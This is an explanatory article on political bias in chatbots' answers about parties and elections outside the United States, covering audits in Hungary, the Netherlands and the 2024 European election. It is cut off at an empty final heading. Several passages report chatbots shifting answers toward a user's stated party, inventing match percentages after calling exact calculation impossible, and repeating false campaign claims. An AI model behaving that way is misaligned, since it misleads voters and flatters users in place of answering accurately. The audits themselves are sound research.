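# Political asymmetry in what language models know and say about parties and elections outside the United States

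## How language models learn about a country's parties, and what political bias can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people ask them what a party wants, who is standing for election and whom to vote for. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13 percent of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their choice. Models describe some parties more accurately than others, give answers on policy that are closer to some parties' positions than to others', and name some parties as the best choice more often than voters' own views justify.

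Most research concerns the United States, which has two large parties. Voters elsewhere may choose among five, ten or fifteen, some of them founded after the model's training text was written. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* describes tests that Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, ran during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to match voters who held the Tisza Party's views to Tisza, which then won a two-thirds majority. According to the news portal GMX, the researchers suggested that possible causes were gaps in training data, moderation systems and weak handling of Hungarian. Telling these causes apart requires some understanding of how a model produces statements about a party.

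### From training text to an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text, mostly web pages, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The model learns about the Portuguese Socialists from sentences about them in that collection, rather than from a table of parties entered by hand. The collection will contain far more about a party with forty years of press coverage in a widely spoken language than about one formed in a country of ten million people a year before the collection ends. It will contain nothing about events after that date.

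Ceron and colleagues studied the political content of these collections by drawing random samples from four open pretraining datasets, keeping the English documents, and using two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5.4 percent had a political leaning. Depending on the dataset, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Common topics included the federal government, gun laws and agriculture in California, so much of the politics that a model learns from English text is American.

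Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Alignment tuning trains it to answer questions. Developers first train it on example dialogues, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then show it pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and adjust the weights towards the preferred kind. Many companies add rules for political questions, such as a ban on recommending candidates. OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers publish the data for these stages. Ceron and colleagues found that around 2.5 percent of the documents in its tuning data were political, a smaller share than in its pretraining data. But the mix was more lopsided, with about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the example dialogues and about 4.5 in the preference data.

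A model's weights are fixed before a voter asks it a question, so it has to get current facts from elsewhere. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced how chatbots do this. The model starts with what it learned in training, writes its own search queries, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and cites a handful. For 18 days before the US elections of November 2026, they asked five models about each of 35 Senate races. Most pairs of models, given the same question on the same day, shared less than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's citations went to news sources, and almost none went to campaign sites. These differences affect whether a voter gets a party's programme in the party's words, in a journalist's, or not at all.

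### Three explanations and what each predicts

The data-coverage explanation attributes an asymmetry to pretraining data that covers parties unevenly or ends too early. If this is right, errors should be concentrated among new and small parties, whatever their politics, and should decrease when the user includes the missing facts in the question. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) reports that, in a pilot for a test on Japanese and South Korean parties, models had limited and unreliable knowledge of minor parties under every question format. The test therefore kept only the four largest parties in each country. But a shortage of text probably doesn't explain why a model would leave out a well-documented party that has been in parliament for fifty years.

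The retrieval explanation is that the asymmetry comes from the pages the chatbot finds and reads. If so, turning search off or replacing the pages should change the result. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, put similar questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which had live web access, and to a version of ChatGPT without it. That comparison can suggest an effect of search but cannot isolate one, because the two products also differ in their instructions and rules. A better test would keep the model the same and change only its access to the web. Even that would not fully separate the effect of search from what the model learned in training, because the model writes the search queries and is unlikely to search for a party whose name it did not learn.

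The alignment-tuning explanation attributes a model's political lean to the example dialogues, the ratings and the developer's political rules. It predicts that a base model will differ from the tuned model made from it. The published evidence on this conflicts. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reads earlier studies as showing that base models start near the political centre and that tuning moves them left. Ceron and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on 239 policy statements from seven European countries and found that the base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions. They also compared the model's positions on eight policy issues with the positions in its training documents. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was about 0.91 for the base model and rose only to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

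Part of this conflict may come from the measurement. A base model often contradicts itself when the wording changes, and its contradictory answers average out near the middle, so a score near the centre can mean that the model has no stable answer. Meanwhile, a correlation over eight issues in one model family is limited evidence for a general claim, and Ceron and colleagues say that it cannot show cause. Neither kind of study captures rules that a company adds to a chatbot already in use, since those rules don't change the model's weights.

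The explanations can also be true at the same time. Tuning might teach a model to decline questions about extreme parties, while sparse training data leaves it with little information about new ones and search fills that gap with whatever the news covered that week.

### Four things that go by the name of bias

Political scientists tend to avoid the phrase "political bias". In statistics, bias is the distance between an estimate and the truth, but Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that political neutrality has no agreed definition to measure from. Using a separate name for each thing people mean by "bias" solves part of this problem.

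A model has a knowledge gap when it reports some parties' positions more accurately than others', or omits some parties altogether. This can be checked against the facts. A lean is how close a model's own policy answers are to those of one party or side. An average score can be a misleading measure of lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that models with a moderate overall score often gave strongly partisan answers on single topics, which cancelled out in the average.

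Over-recommendation means naming a party as the best choice more often than a stated baseline would. Its size is the share of answers that name the party minus the party's share under the baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. Unequal refusal means refusing to answer questions about one party, person or side more often than comparable questions about others, or refusing in one language and answering in another. Barmettler cites a study in which Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English.

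An imaginary country with four parties shows how one of these can occur without the others. A tester writes 1,000 voter profiles, and a published matching rule assigns 250 to each party. The chatbot describes all four programmes correctly, its own policy answers agree with each party equally often, and it never refuses. But whenever the Farmers' Party is a close second for a voter, the chatbot recommends it instead of the best match. This happens 150 times, so the Farmers' Party gets 400 recommendations instead of 250, an over-recommendation of 15 percentage points. Neither a quiz on party programmes nor a policy questionnaire would detect this.

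A model can also slant its answers without making a recommendation. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American users put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, answers still made a small shift towards the user's own party, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which seems to come from what they emphasised.

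### Many parties, and three ways to locate them

Under proportional representation, a party's share of seats roughly follows its share of votes, so small parties can survive and governments are usually coalitions. In Germany, a party normally needs at least 5 percent of the vote to get seats from its list votes, while in the Netherlands it needs only enough votes for one of the 150 seats. Hungary and Japan combine party lists with single-member districts. In these multiparty systems, voters often have two or three parties they would consider, and it matters if a chatbot nudges them from one to another, even when both are on the same side of the political spectrum.

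To compare countries, researchers sort parties into party families, which are groups with similar origins and ideas, such as social democrats, Christian democrats, liberals, greens and nationalists. Damião and colleagues assigned parties and politicians to the political groups of the European Parliament, then merged those into five blocs, from radical left to radical right. This shortcut is practical but rough, because membership of a parliamentary group depends partly on political bargaining. Hungary's Fidesz, for example, sat with the centre-right group until 2021. Party families fit even less well outside Europe. Japan's Komeito grew out of a Buddhist lay movement and has no obvious European counterpart.

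Families say which parties resemble each other. Saying where a party stands takes an instrument, and three recur in this field. A voting advice application is a website that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the recorded positions of parties or candidates and ranks them by a published rule. Germany has the Wahl-O-Mat and Switzerland has Smartvote, whose 2023 questionnaire had 75 questions. Smartvote codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. To compare a model with a party, Barmettler squares the difference between their answers on each question, averages the squares and computes

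agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²).

Answers of "yes" and "rather yes" score almost 94 on that question, while "yes" and "no" score 0. Anyone can repeat the calculation. This is the main difference from general-purpose chatbots, which, as Simon notes, disclose no clear method for matching voters to parties. However, the questionnaire's designers still choose the statements, and a different selection can favour a different party.

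In an expert survey, political scientists place parties on numbered scales and the organisers average their judgements. The best known for Europe is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which began in 1999. It has a general left–right scale from 0 to 10 and separate scales for economic policy, social and cultural questions, and European integration. Experts can consider what a party does in office as well as what it promises, but their judgements also reflect its general reputation, whether or not that reputation is deserved.

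The Manifesto Project analyses parties' election programmes in 67 countries. Trained coders split each manifesto into short statements, called quasi-sentences, assign each one a policy category, and report the percentage of the text in each category. Attia and Chudziak stress that this percentage measures how much a party wrote about an issue, not its position on it. The categories are also easy to misread. "Economic Goals" covers only general statements that fit no other category, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

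These instruments do not always agree. Attia and Chudziak cite earlier work in which models placed parties from their names alone, and the results matched expert surveys closely and manifesto coding least. This may be because models, like experts, have learned parties' reputations, while hardly anyone writes down what share of a manifesto deals with welfare. Expert surveys run every few years and manifesto coding takes time, so a party that rose since the last round may be missing from both the model and the data used to check it.

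### The American finding, and why its scale does not travel

In the United States, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that six leading models leaned left on three questionnaires. On the most partisan survey questions, however, all six moved to the Republican side when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. American raters in the study behind *AI's Political Architecture* also judged all the major models of late summer 2025 except Gemini to be left-leaning. The pattern has exceptions. The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that when researchers demanded a single name through the developer interface, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent.

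None of this applies directly to Dutch or Japanese parties. In a two-party system, moving away from one party usually means moving towards the other, so a single number can describe the result. That number is less informative when there are ten parties, because "left of centre" might mean closest to the social democrats, the greens or the communists, and a voter who asks for advice is given only one of them. Many parties also combine positions that are split between the two sides in American politics, such as generous pensions and strict limits on immigration. On a single left–right scale those positions cancel out, and the party is placed in the centre, where its own voters would not place it.

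The questions are American too. Törnberg and Schimmel picked their most partisan items by the gap between Democratic and Republican survey answers. An item that splits Americans, such as whether government should guarantee health coverage, may hardly separate the large parties of a country that settled the matter decades ago. The list also omits disputes that decide elections in other countries, such as those over a customs union or a minority language.

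In their European test, Damião and colleagues counted which parties and politicians came up in answers to neutral questions. In the United States, the same questions would mostly have brought up both parties, which tells a researcher little, so they added questions about election issues and checked whether the answers favoured topics that matter more to Republican or to Democratic voters. Both tests collected answers in the same way, but the European one measured skew towards a party family, while the American one measured skew towards one party's issues.

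## Hungary 2026: a leading opposition party that chatbots left out

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 ended sixteen years of government by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human-rights organisation, Péter Magyar's Tisza Party won 53.2 percent of the vote and 71 percent of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. Fidesz and its small ally KDNP won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. The far-right party Mi Hazánk took the remaining six seats with 5.6 percent. Three weeks earlier, when researchers gave ChatGPT a list of views identical to Tisza's and asked which party to vote for, it almost never named Tisza.

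The researchers, from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), published a preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), five days before the vote, and the full study in July.

### How the test worked

Five parties had registered national lists: Fidesz, Tisza, Mi Hazánk, the centre-left Democratic Coalition (DK) and the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP). Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, gave Liberties a draft of its questionnaire with the parties' positions. The researchers used these to write five profiles, each of an imaginary voter who agreed with one party on everything.

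They pasted each profile into two chatbots with one of two requests. In the first, the user said they were undecided and asked "Who should I vote for?" In the second, the user asked what percentage of their views matched each party. They repeated each combination ten times, which produced 200 answers (5 profiles × 2 requests × 2 chatbots × 10 repetitions).

The researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT on 23 March and Gemini on 24 March. They started a clean session each time, with Hungarian language settings and a network connection that appeared to be in Hungary. Two people coded the answers independently, and the research lead reviewed their disagreements. Voksmonitor had not yet released its tool, so neither chatbot could have copied the right matches from its website.

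Each profile copies one party's positions exactly, so a perfect matcher would rank that party first ten times out of ten.

### Fidesz and Tisza side by side

The preliminary report covers the Fidesz and Tisza profiles. These are its counts for the request for voting advice:

| Out of 10 answers | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
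| Named the matching party as the best fit | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Included parties not on the ballot | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

ChatGPT named DK as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. Polls had consistently put DK below the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament, and it won no seats. Other answers mentioned Momentum, a liberal party that was not running.

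ChatGPT did not over-recommend Fidesz. It picked Fidesz in only half of the answers where Fidesz was correct, and the parties that Liberties reported it offering to Tisza's voters were also in the opposition. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, Liberties' summary of the April findings, Arning (2026) still concluded that the chatbots ended up favouring the ruling party, because a vote for a party below the threshold may be wasted and because only voters with Fidesz's views got clear advice. The second reason applies only to Gemini, which recommended Fidesz outright. In the other three columns of the table, the chatbots gave long analyses that pointed towards certain parties without explicitly recommending one, sometimes after formally refusing to choose for the user.

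The two chatbots differed more when the researchers asked for percentages. ChatGPT never gave one for Tisza, while Gemini did in 90 percent of its answers, nearly as often as it did for Fidesz (95 percent). ChatGPT declined to give any percentages in 10 percent of its answers and scored both Fidesz and DK in the other 90 percent. It scored Mi Hazánk in 70 percent of all its answers and MKKP in 5 percent. Gemini scored DK and Momentum every time, but it scored Mi Hazánk and MKKP, which were both on the ballot, in fewer than half of its answers.

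The match percentages were unstable. ChatGPT once gave the same Fidesz profile a 25–35 percent match with the Socialist Party (MSZP), which had no national list, and another time a 60–70 percent match. Gemini sometimes placed almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile. Both chatbots often warned that an exact calculation was impossible, then gave figures anyway. Liberties found no consistent method behind the figures for comparing positions.

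### What changed between April and July

Liberties released the full study on 21 July and called for the European Union to regulate chatbots as very large search engines, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). In the results reported in April, ChatGPT never picked Tisza for the Tisza profile. In the full study, it missed Tisza in 90 percent of cases, or one success in ten, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*. Marton (2026), in the Norwegian news report *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, also gives one success in ten as ChatGPT's best result. The coders may have reclassified a single answer.

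GMX also says ChatGPT recommended Fidesz directly in about half of the tests. In April, Liberties had counted these answers as analyses that presented Fidesz as the most relevant party without directly recommending it. The full study supported the earlier finding on outdated parties, as 96 percent of answers across both chatbots included parties that were not on the national ballot.

With samples this small, a single answer can change the conclusion. If ChatGPT were equally good at recognising both profiles, a gap as large as April's, 0 against 5 out of ten, would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. For a gap of 1 against 5, the figure is about 14 percent, which many researchers would not treat as evidence of a difference. On the same assumption, Gemini's gap of 1 against 10 would arise by chance about once in 8,000 tries. Most of the headlines were about ChatGPT, but Gemini's answers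 are stronger evidence that a chatbot recognised Fidesz's voters more easily than Tisza's.

Asking a chatbot the same question ten times also shows only how much its answers to that question vary. Liberties wrote one profile per party, and real voters rarely agree with a party on everything. Liberties called its findings indicative rather than definitive.

The study also does not show that chatbots changed any votes, and Liberties does not claim that they did. Arning notes that nobody knows how many people use AI for political advice. Tisza still won its two-thirds majority. Simon sees the danger in closer elections, where bad advice could matter more.

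### The fact-checkers' test

A few days before the vote, the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz ran its own test and added two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and X's Grok. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes questions with a party's campaign message built in. One asked whom to vote for if the user didn't want Brussels to take away Hungarians' 13th and 14th monthly pension payments. The chatbots could accept or correct the premise, and Lakmusz counted how often each one repeated something false or misleading.

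ChatGPT and Copilot repeated no inaccurate claims from Fidesz. Gemini reinforced such claims in half of the cases, and Grok repeated false or misleading elements in five of eight answers. Copilot did worst on Tisza's messages, with errors in five answers, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each made errors in one.

These results neither confirm nor contradict those of Liberties, because the tasks differ. When a chatbot checks a claim about pensions, the user has already supplied the topic. To match a voter with a party, it has to list the parties itself and recall where each one stands. ChatGPT did well at the first task and badly at the second. The fact-checkers' test counts against the idea that chatbots in general favoured one side in Hungary, since Fidesz's messages more easily misled Gemini and Grok, and Tisza's more easily misled Copilot. But the test had only a handful of questions per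 party.

### A new party and an old list

Tisza's history makes the data-coverage explanation plausible. Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the government in February 2024 and took over Tisza, then an almost unknown party. In June 2024, Tisza won about 30 percent of the Hungarian vote for the European Parliament. According to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026), Fidesz intensified its online campaign in 2025, after it became clear that most younger voters were leaning towards Tisza.

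Pretraining text that ended in autumn 2024 would include only a few months of coverage of Tisza, but many years of articles about Fidesz, DK and Momentum. A model trained on that text would probably list older opposition parties first when asked to name Hungarian ones.

Rónay (2026), in a commentary in the newspaper Népszava, argues that the models were stuck in an older political reality, with some fifteen years of government communication, press articles and analysis about Fidesz and much less text about Tisza. The commentary is headlined *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* ("AI steered Hungarians towards Viktor Orbán"), but Rónay rejects the idea that the models were biased in Orbán's favour.

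ChatGPT's percentage scores fit this account well, as they seem to reflect the parliament elected in 2022. ChatGPT scored Fidesz, DK, Mi Hazánk, Momentum and MSZP, which had all won seats that year. Of the two parties on the 2026 ballot that had won no seats in 2022, it scored MKKP in 5 percent of answers and never scored Tisza.

An outdated party list causes two errors. A chatbot may leave out a new party because its training text is too old or says too little about the party, which a newer model could correct. Germany's BSW, founded in January 2024, raises the same problem. Including parties that have dropped out is harder to fix through training, because the list of registered parties became final only a few weeks before the vote, too late for the training text of any model then in use. A chatbot can get this right only by looking up the ballot or asking the user which parties are standing.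 Nearly every answer included parties that were not running, which suggests that neither chatbot reliably did so.

### Where the data explanation falls short

Rónay's explanation is an inference from the pattern of errors. Liberties tested two chatbots as released and did not compare models trained on older and newer text, or the same model with search on and off. The preliminary report identifies the chatbots only as free versions and does not say when their training data ends. Arning said the cause could be a shortage of information or "other reasons", and saw no sign that the bias was deliberate.

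Some of the results are hard to explain by saying that the chatbots didn't know of Tisza. ChatGPT mentioned the party in 3 of its 20 answers to requests for advice, so it could produce the name. Gemini mentioned Tisza in 7 of 10 answers to the Tisza profile but picked it only once. Gemini clearly knew of the party, but either it didn't know the party's positions well enough or it couldn't tell them apart from those of other parties.

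The second possibility does not require any difference in knowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that a questionnaire has 30 statements, and that Tisza agrees with DK on 26 of them and with Fidesz on 8. Only four statements separate Tisza from DK, so a few errors about the parties' positions can reverse their order. A Fidesz voter is easier to identify because most of their answers differ from the opposition's. A chatbot could therefore have equally good knowledge of all three parties and still identify Fidesz far more often. The real levels of agreement could be calculated from Voksmonitor's data. If DK came a close second under Voksmonitor's own matching rule, naming DK would be a much smaller mistake than naming a party that disagreed with the voter on half of the statements, but a count of first places treats both mistakes alike.

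But the positions Tisza shares with DK don't explain why ChatGPT never gave Tisza a percentage. The user had asked for a score for each party, so two similar parties should have received similar scores. A missing or outdated party list is still the better explanation for ChatGPT, while Gemini's main problem was probably matching positions to parties.

Search may explain some of the difference between the two. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* recorded which sources ten free AI assistants used in answers about Hungary, mostly between June 2025 and April 2026. For Hungarian-language questions about politics, Tisza's own website was the fifth most-used source, with 3.4 percent of citations, so assistants that searched could find information about the party. But nearly a third of ChatGPT's citations about Hungary were to EU institutions and the news agency Reuters,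 which are unlikely to provide a party's position on a long list of domestic questions. Gemini's most-cited sources were Google's own pages and the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

That evidence is indirect. The figure for Tisza's website combines all ten assistants, so it does not show that ChatGPT read the site, and some of the answers came after Tisza's victory. The project's questions were also general ones about the country, whereas a chatbot given a ready-made list of opinions might answer without searching.

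The alignment-tuning explanation has the least support here. A general rule against voting advice should have made Gemini equally cautious with both profiles, yet it gave a direct recommendation only for the Fidesz profile. Gemini may apply its refusals unequally, or it may give a firmer answer when it finds a clear match.

An extension of the test could separate most of these possibilities. Researchers could turn search off and add the names of the five registered parties to the prompt, then add the parties' positions in a second version. If the names alone made Tisza appear in the answers, the problem would be the list of parties the chatbot considers. If Tisza appeared only when the positions were added too, the chatbot's information would have included the party's name but not what it stood for. And if the chatbot still recommended DK to Tisza's voters when the prompt contained all the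 facts, neither training data nor search could be the main cause.

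## The Netherlands 2025 and the European Parliament 2024: parties at the edges named too often

Half a year before chatbots often failed to name a large party in Hungary, they kept naming the same two parties in the Netherlands. The Dutch voted on 29 October 2025, when 15 parties held seats in the outgoing parliament. Eight days before the vote, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. According to its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, first in more than 56 percent of cases.

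*Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* (De León, Votta and colleagues) reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the election. One in ten said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. The share was 17 percent among people under 35 and 6 percent among those aged 55 and over. The paper extrapolates the overall result to 1.8 million people, but that figure seems to include children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million eligible voters would be 1.3 million.

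### How the authority tested the chatbots

The Netherlands has two well-known voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, each with 30 statements. For its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used the statements from both to build voter profiles that fitted the positions of different parties. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the three best parties to vote for, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind each profile. The voting tools therefore provided the baseline, as Voksmonitor did in Hungary.

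*Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) reports 1,500 profiles, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 per party, which would make 3,000. Either way, the test was much larger than the Hungarian one, which had ten answers per combination, and chance cannot explain a result of 56 percent for two parties out of 15.

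### Two parties and the rest

Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports separate shares for the two parties. The table compares these with the share each party would have if the profiles were divided equally among all 15 parties, and with the election result.

| Party | First choice of the chatbots | Equal share of profiles | Vote on 29 October | Seats (of 150) |
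|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV (far right) | 30% | 7% | 17% | 26 |
| GroenLinks-PvdA (left) | 25% | 7% | 13% | 20 |
| D66 (social-liberal) | much less often | 7% | 17% | 26 |
| VVD (centre-right liberal) | much less often | 7% | 14% | 22 |
| CDA (Christian democratic) | almost never | 7% | 12% | 18 |
| JA21 (conservative right) | surprisingly often | 7% | 6% | 9 |

The chatbots over-recommended the PVV by about 23 percentage points and GroenLinks-PvdA by about 18 relative to the profiles, or by about 13 and 12 relative to the votes. The profiles are the fairer baseline because the chatbots were asked to match views to parties, not to forecast an election. But the election result shows how much of the electorate the advice neglected. D66 narrowly finished first, and together with the VVD and the CDA it won 43 percent of the vote.

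The chatbots also rarely put the Socialist Party or the Party for the Animals first. They almost never gave first place to the CDA or to three smaller parties: the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which draws much of its support from voters with a migrant background. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, these parties almost never came first even when the input exactly matched the views of one of them. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), which relays a report by Politico, notes that the profiles represented the centrist parties evenly, so a lack of centrist profiles does not explain why centrist advice was scarce.

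The rate varied by chatbot. One, which the press release does not name, put one of the two parties first in more than 80 percent of cases. If all four chatbots answered equally often, the other three must have averaged a little under half. That is still several times the 13 percent expected if each of the 15 parties came first at the same rate.

### The vacuum-cleaner effect

The chatbots matched most left-wing progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative profiles with the PVV. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this pattern a *stofzuigereffect*, or vacuum-cleaner effect.

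A single left–right score can miss this completely. Suppose six parties stand at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and a tester writes 100 profiles for each. A chatbot recommends the party at 2 for every profile written for the three left-hand parties, and the party at 8 for all the others. The average position of the recommended parties is 5, the same as the average of the profiles. The score shows no bias, although four of the six parties are never recommended.

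A measure of concentration does detect it. Political scientists use the effective number of parties, which they calculate by squaring each party's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Six equal parties give a figure of 6, and the chatbot in the example reduces this to 2. The figure for the Dutch profiles is 15 if every party had the same number of profiles, and the figure for the votes cast in October is between 8 and 9. The chatbots' advice gave one party 30 percent and another 25 percent, so its figure can be at most about 6, however the other parties divided the rest. One chatbot named those two parties in more than 80 percent of cases, so its figure can be at most about 3.

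The chatbots favoured the largest party on each side. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats in 2023, and Parodi and Sterling (2025) reported in *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* that the two parties were polling at 20 and 16 percent. The authority called the chatbots' picture of Dutch politics polarised, and Al Jazeera wrote that they favoured parties on the fringes, but these descriptions are only partly right. The PVV is a far-right party, but GroenLinks-PvdA joins two long-established parties, and its leader, Frans Timmermans, had been a vice-president of the European Commission. The SGP, which is well to the right on social questions, almost never came first.

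### Fame, crude matching or tuning

A party's fame alone does not explain the results well. The VVD supplied the prime minister for almost 14 years until 2024 and won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA in 2023, so plenty has been written about it, yet it was rarely the chatbots' first recommendation. JA21 won a single seat in 2023, but Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien note that chatbots recommended it surprisingly often although it was young and had less media coverage. Training data coverage is a little better as an explanation for the CDA, which fell to five seats in 2023 and then recovered, because a model with older training text might treat it as a party in decline.

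Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick a party that fits the user's side and "seems like a safe choice". It may also fail to separate parties that agree on most issues. Together, these two suggestions explain a good deal. For example, a chatbot might recognise a profile as left-wing but be unable to tell which left-wing party fits best. Its training might make GroenLinks-PvdA seem 40 percent likely and two smaller parties 30 percent each. If it always names the likeliest party, a small advantage in familiarity gives GroenLinks-PvdA every one of these recommendations. Centrist parties do badly under this kind of matching because the chatbot first puts their voters on one side or the other. JA21 is an exception, but its support was growing in 2025, and a chatbot that searched the web could have picked that up.

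A chatbot might also have tried to predict how someone would vote. More people with broadly right-wing views vote for a large party than for a small one, so the large party is a reasonable guess, but that doesn't answer the question of whose positions fit best. Such predictions would not justify the totals either, because the two parties were polling at a combined 36 percent but received 56 percent of first places.

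Alignment tuning doesn't explain the direction of the errors. If tuning had pulled the advice to the left, GroenLinks-PvdA should have gained more than the PVV, but the PVV gained more. Other researchers have measured models' own political lean by having them vote on Dutch parliamentary motions, but that is separate from the advice they give voters. Companies had announced measures against voting advice, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that these often did not work. Tuning could still account for some of the spread between chatbots, as could differences in how they search. It is also unclear whether either explains Gemini's extra recommendations of the AfD in Germany.

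According to AFP, the authority stressed that nobody had biased the chatbots on purpose and attributed the errors to how chatbots work. This explanation is reasonable, but the test could not confirm it because the authority, like Liberties, observed the finished products only from the outside.

The design shares two other limits with the Hungarian test. Each profile represented a voter who fits one party well, and the headline figures count only the party ranked first, although the authority asked for three. De León and colleagues, who study political communication at the University of Amsterdam, accepted the findings without raising such objections.

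### An audit without a voter's opinions

The Dutch chatbots were given the user's views on 30 issues, whereas Damião and colleagues studied what happens when the user reveals nothing. In the week before the European Parliament election of 9 June 2024, they put neutral questions to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) and two chatbots (Copilot and ChatGPT) and counted which parties and politicians came up.

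Damião and colleagues ran 25 bots on the search engines, from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. Each bot was an automated browser that typed at human speed, scrolled through the results and connected through a home internet address in its country. It entered six short queries, such as "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for european elections 2024?", in English or the main local language. The bots collected 1,455 first pages with eight results each. The researchers also asked the chatbots four longer questions in the local languages and got 128 answers. They collected a little under half of these by hand and the rest through ChatGPT's developer interface.

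GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, picked out the political names, and the researchers checked all of its work for the European election. For search engines it read only headlines and web addresses, and for chatbots the whole answer. Damião and colleagues then compared each bloc's share of mentions with three benchmarks: its seats after the 2019 election, its projected seats in polls, and its share of mentions in about 21,500 news items from popular outlets. For each country they calculated

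difference = share of mentions − share in the benchmark

and averaged the results over the five countries. A positive figure means that a bloc came up more often than the benchmark would predict.

### What the search engines returned

Most search results led to general pages about the election, and only 7 percent of Bing's named a party or politician. On every search engine, the results that did name one mentioned the radical right more than any other bloc. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the radical right got more mentions than all the other blocs combined. The pattern held across countries, except for Google in Germany and Austria.

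Google overrepresented the radical right by 32 percentage points compared with the 2019 results, 30 compared with the polls and 17 compared with media coverage. The gap with media coverage is the most important because newspapers already covered the radical right more than its electoral strength would suggest in every country except Poland.

The number of pages makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because bots that send the same query at the same moment get nearly the same results. To correct for this, Damião and colleagues averaged over the bots and tested differences between queries, and the skew remained significant. But the finding rests on six queries, which the researchers wrote themselves.

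The way they formed the blocs may also inflate the radical right's share of mentions, although it should inflate the benchmarks as well. Their "radical right" included regionalist and confessional parties, which the Chapel Hill Expert Survey lists separately and some of which are moderate. They also counted any mention of the European Conservatives and Reformists group as radical right, because most of its member parties fell into that class.

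Damião and colleagues also did not measure tone, so a headline about a candidate's disgrace counted the same as one about a successful rally. They defend the choice by citing research in which visibility affected votes whatever the tone. That may be true, but the finding shows only who gets attention in search results, not whom search engines favour.

Damião and colleagues could not tell what produced the skew. People may search for radical-right parties or click on their pages more often, and the parties may be better at getting their pages ranked highly. The first two causes are hard to separate from their effects, since a high ranking itself attracts clicks.

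### What the chatbots answered

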